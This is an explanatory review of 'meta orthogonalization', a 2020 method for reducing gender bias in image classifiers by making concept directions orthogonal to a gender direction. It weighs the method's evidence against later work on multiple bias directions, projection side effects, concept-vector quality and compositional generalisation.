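In their workshop poster, David and colleagues claim "significant gains across all metrics" over adversarial debiasing on COCO, but only the gain in projection bias, which the method directly trains for, is clear. Its advantage in discrepancy over the adversarial model that works on images is less than one standard error, and the stronger adversarial model, which works on the last block, has no discrepancy figure. The leakage advantage depends on results from separate experiments, and on balanced COCO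 the adversarial model is ahead by more than 15 points.

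## Does making concept directions orthogonal make a classifier fair?

Nobody has proved that it does. David and colleagues have only empirical evidence of a link between orthogonality and definitions of fairness, and they call the mathematical link an open question. They also doubt that full orthogonality is the right goal for every class, because gender affects each class differently in real data. They suggest giving each class its own threshold, so that training tolerates some projection bias, but they didn't test this. A threshold would change how far training turns a class vector, but the method would still depend on the angle being a good measure of bias.

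### What a right angle leaves open

Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The oven vector is (1, 0) and the bias direction is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so projection bias is zero. But the oven score is the first activation and the gender score is the second, so the two scores correlate at 0.8.

For any class vector β and bias direction ν, the correlation between the scores is

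βᵀΣν / √(βᵀΣβ · νᵀΣν)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Projection bias leaves out Σ. The two measures are sure to agree only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The penalty can also make things worse by this standard. With the same activations, a class vector of (1, −0.8) gives a score that has no correlation with gender, but its projection bias is −0.62, so training would push it away from that position.

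Whitening the activations, which means transforming them to be uncorrelated with equal variances, would make a right angle equivalent to zero correlation. But zero correlation isn't the same as fairness. Suppose half the images in a dataset contain an oven, half show a woman and the other half a man, and 90% show either a woman with an oven or a man without one. A perfect oven detector and a perfect gender detector would correlate at 0.8 on these images. The oven detector would still find every oven, so its opportunity discrepancy would be zero. An oven detector that partly responds to women could have the same correlation with gender but miss ovens beside men. Comparing error rates for men and women would reveal this difference, but measuring the angle or the correlation would not. David and colleagues advise users to test simple fairness definitions before deploying a debiased model.

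The class scores also come from the network's later layers, not from the concept vectors. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show that concept vectors can be made orthogonal without changing a network's predictions. They leave a trained network as it is and fit the vectors for all concepts together, with a penalty on the cosine between each pair. In tests on celebrity faces and computer-generated birds, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal and detected their concepts nearly as well as before. They also warn that too strong a penalty will probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts.

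David and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. The newly fitted vectors on COCO were also orthogonal on average, so training must have changed the activations. Leakage, which also reflects the later layers, seems to have fallen on the unbalanced version, although the loss had no term for reducing it.

### Is one gender direction enough?

When the class vector is orthogonal to the bias direction, moving the activations along the bias direction doesn't change the score from the class vector. This would be enough to make the classifier fair if replacing a man with a woman in a photograph moved the activations only along that direction.

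Making concept directions orthogonal is unlikely to make a classifier fair, given the evidence on how gender appears in photographs. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* tested how well classifiers could tell images labelled "female" from images labelled "male" using only part of the information in COCO. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random "female" image as more likely to be "female" than a random "male" image. Guessing gives 50%.

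| Information available | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4 |
| List of objects in the image | 75.4 |
| Image with a box covering the person | 70.8 |
| Size and position of that box alone | 58.0 |
| Pose, with size and position removed | 58.0 |
| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0 |

Even ten randomly chosen object labels gave an AUC of 58.0%. When the researchers trained the adversarial method of Wang and colleagues to hide gender in the images, 76.8% of the pixels it removed belonged to the background. They don't claim that every trace of gender causes harm, but they conclude that attempts to remove gender also remove information the classifier needs. Instead, they recommend methods that take gender into account explicitly, such as training separate classifiers for different groups.

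Meta orthogonalization avoids some of this criticism because it doesn't try to erase gender. However, it combines all the gender cues into one direction, and a class vector can be orthogonal to that direction while still using the individual cues. Suppose one activation responds to poses typical of women in the dataset and another to colours typical of their photographs. If the bias direction is (1, 1), a class vector of (1, −1) is orthogonal to it. The two cues cancel when both are present, but the pose alone still raises the score, for example when a woman in a typical pose is photographed against a green sports field.

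Some of the gender cues are also objects the network has to recognise. Ties and skateboards are among the most useful objects for identifying images of men, and handbags and hair driers for images of women. A gender detector trained on COCO will probably respond to handbags, so the penalty may discourage the network from using the features that identify a handbag. The thresholds David and colleagues suggest could help.

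The direction also depends on the images used to find it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, including Fong, fitted two vectors for each of 32 concepts in a single scene classifier, one from each of two image collections. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on one collection and 88.1% on the other. But the average cosine between a concept's two vectors was only about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees. For "rock", the cosine was −0.024. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

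A cosine near zero doesn't show that two vectors represent unrelated things. A class vector could be orthogonal to the gender direction found in COCO but not to one found in other photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend finding concept directions with images similar to the network's training data, and David and colleagues took both from the same dataset. They didn't test whether the class vectors were also orthogonal to concept directions found in images from elsewhere.

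Even within one dataset, a network can represent gender along several directions. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied face-photograph embeddings from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used from the embeddings, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process. The first classifier was 94.7% accurate. Accuracy was still 92.9% after they removed one direction, but it fell to 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten.

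If layer3 of a ResNet-50 also has more than one gender direction, a class vector could be orthogonal to the main one and still align with several others. Refitting the gender detectors during training might not solve this, because meta orthogonalization leaves gender in the activations and the detectors may keep finding much the same direction. Zhao and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, finds new directions because it deletes the old ones.

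Penalising more directions can also remove much more than the intended attribute. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for age, accuracy in predicting race fell from 71.4% to 30.8%. They settled on five directions for practical tasks. In one test, CLIP assigned photographs of people to 52 occupations. The average gap between two demographic groups in how often it predicted each occupation fell from 11.6 to 9.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. The method had removed most of the linear information about gender in the face photographs, yet this gap shrank by only about a seventh. Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since the measure doesn't adjust for how often each group actually appears in each occupation.

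### Does removing one bias strengthen others?

*WRING Out The Bias* gives a reason to expect that removing a direction from a finished embedding has side effects. Vision-language models compare embeddings by their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Removing a component shortens an embedding, so its cosines with all directions orthogonal to that component increase in magnitude.

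For example, suppose a search query has an embedding of length 1, with a component of length 0.6 that relates to the background of a photograph. Without that component, the length is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the query was closer to labradors than to pit bulls by a cosine difference of 0.20, and breed is orthogonal to background, the difference becomes 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25. In general,

new bias = old bias × (old length / new length)

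and here the factor is 1.25. If the two concepts aren't orthogonal, a second term appears, which can increase or reduce the bias. The paper's alternative is to rotate the embedding until it is equally close to each group, for instance to indoor and outdoor scenes. The length stays the same, so biases in orthogonal directions do too.

It's less certain how much this factor matters in practice. It is the same for every image in a given query, so it can't change the order of the search results on its own. The order changes because background no longer contributes and the remaining concepts decide more of the ranking. In the paper's main experiments, projection changed the bias on untargeted concepts more than rotation did, but the measure counts decreases as well as increases. In a more direct test, on predicting hair colour, removing gender raised the accuracy gap between age groups from 1.57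 to 5.05 points with projection and to 4.07 with rotation. The gap for skin tone rose from 5.30 to 6.36 with projection and to 8.88 with rotation, so rotation isn't always safer.

The proof is about projection after training, so it does not apply directly to meta orthogonalization, which never removes a component from an embedding. But a similar effect could still arise if gender becomes less useful for detecting ovens, because the classification loss may push the network to rely more on other shortcuts, such as kitchen tiles. David and colleagues measured bias for only one attribute in each dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

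### Detecting a concept and removing its effect

Meta orthogonalization uses concept vectors chosen for how well they detect a concept. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors are also best for removing a concept's influence. They compared 16 ways of computing concept vectors on three pretrained image models. For each vector, they projected its direction out of the model's final embedding and checked how a small classifier's predictions changed.

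The most controlled tests used pairs of images that were identical except for an added watermark or distortion, which lowered accuracy. The tests measured how much of the lost accuracy was restored by projection. The table shows results for one model, SigLIP. "Detection" is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. "Remaining loss" is 0 if projection restores all the lost accuracy and 1 if it restores none. The two watermark columns cover different pairings of a watermark and a class.

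| Method | Watermark 1: detection | Remaining loss | Watermark 2: detection | Remaining loss | Glass blur: detection | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 1.50 |

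Linear artificial tomography takes the difference between the two embeddings in each pair and finds the main axis of those differences. It detected watermarks poorly but removed most of their effect. Logistic regression, which David and colleagues use for their concept vectors, detected watermarks much better but left about half to two-thirds of the loss. Three of the methods detected glass blur perfectly, but projection restored almost nothing. A vector can therefore detect gender very well without capturing how gender affects the predictions.

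Other results from Zaigrajew and colleagues are more favourable to orthogonality. They used another model, DINOv2, to compute vectors for 39 attributes of celebrity faces, and recorded each vector's highest cosine with any other. The average was 0.17 for support vector machines and 0.82 for differences of means. Projecting out an attribute changed accuracy on faces without that attribute by 0.02 points with support vector machines and 15.3 points with differences of means, so the more orthogonal vectors did less damage in this comparison. But orthogonality can't be the whole explanation, because a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings down into many rarely active features, had an average highest cosine of 1.00 and changed accuracy by only 0.01 points.

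The values 0.17 and 0.82 are for the same attributes in the same model, so the angle between concept vectors depends heavily on the method used to compute them. A projection bias near zero for vectors from logistic regression may not be near zero for vectors computed another way.

### Orthogonality and unfamiliar combinations

The strongest theoretical support comes from work on compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar things in new combinations. A classifier trained mostly on ovens beside women needs this ability to recognise ovens beside men. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what structure a model's embeddings must have if the model can do this.

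Their theorem covers concepts with two values, such as oven or no oven and woman or man, and linear classifiers trained on fixed embeddings with a standard loss. With k concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations. The classifiers train on some of these, either any set of just over half or a small set of k + 1 that differ from a common starting point in one concept each. Uselis and colleagues require the classifiers to label all combinations correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they trained on. They prove that two things must then be true:

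- Each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, for example one for "oven" plus one for "woman".
- The change from "no oven" to "oven" is orthogonal to the change from "man" to "woman", and likewise for every other pair of concepts.

The proof uses the fact that training of this kind approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. If the probabilities are the same for every permitted training set, every training example must lie on the edge of that margin. Switching one concept therefore always shifts the embedding in the same way, and the classifier's weights point along that shift. Conversely, embeddings with both properties allow this kind of generalisation.

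This result is close to the theorem that David and colleagues lacked. A classifier that labels every combination correctly detects ovens equally often beside men and women, so its opportunity discrepancy is zero. But the result requires both properties, and meta orthogonalization encourages only the second. Suppose images of women have activations of (1, 1) with an oven and (0, 1) without one, while images of men have activations of (0.5, 0) in both cases. The oven vector is (1, 0) and the bias direction is (0, 1), so projection bias is zero. Yet the network can detect every oven beside a woman and can only guess beside a man. The first property rules this out because it requires adding an oven to shift the activations equally for men and women.

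The theorem also assumes linear classifiers, but in the 2020 method, nonlinear layers follow layer3. The theorem describes models that already generalise well, so it doesn't show that pushing a biased network's concept directions towards orthogonality will make the network generalise.

Uselis and colleagues also measured these properties in pretrained models. The average cosine between changes in different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, so training seems to make these changes closer to orthogonal. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings. Models that fitted this pattern better were more accurate on new combinations. This correlation is evidence that the first property matters, and the 2020 penalty doesn't target that property.

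### Later use of the method

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of meta orthogonalization. David and colleagues last updated the public code on 7 December 2020, five days before the workshop. By the end of July 2025, four people had starred it on GitHub and one had copied it. David and colleagues had suggested using the method to reduce gender bias in image captions, since the debiasing loss doesn't depend on the network's task. The later debiasing methods described here mostly adjust the vectors or embeddings of trained models, which requires no retraining or meta-step.
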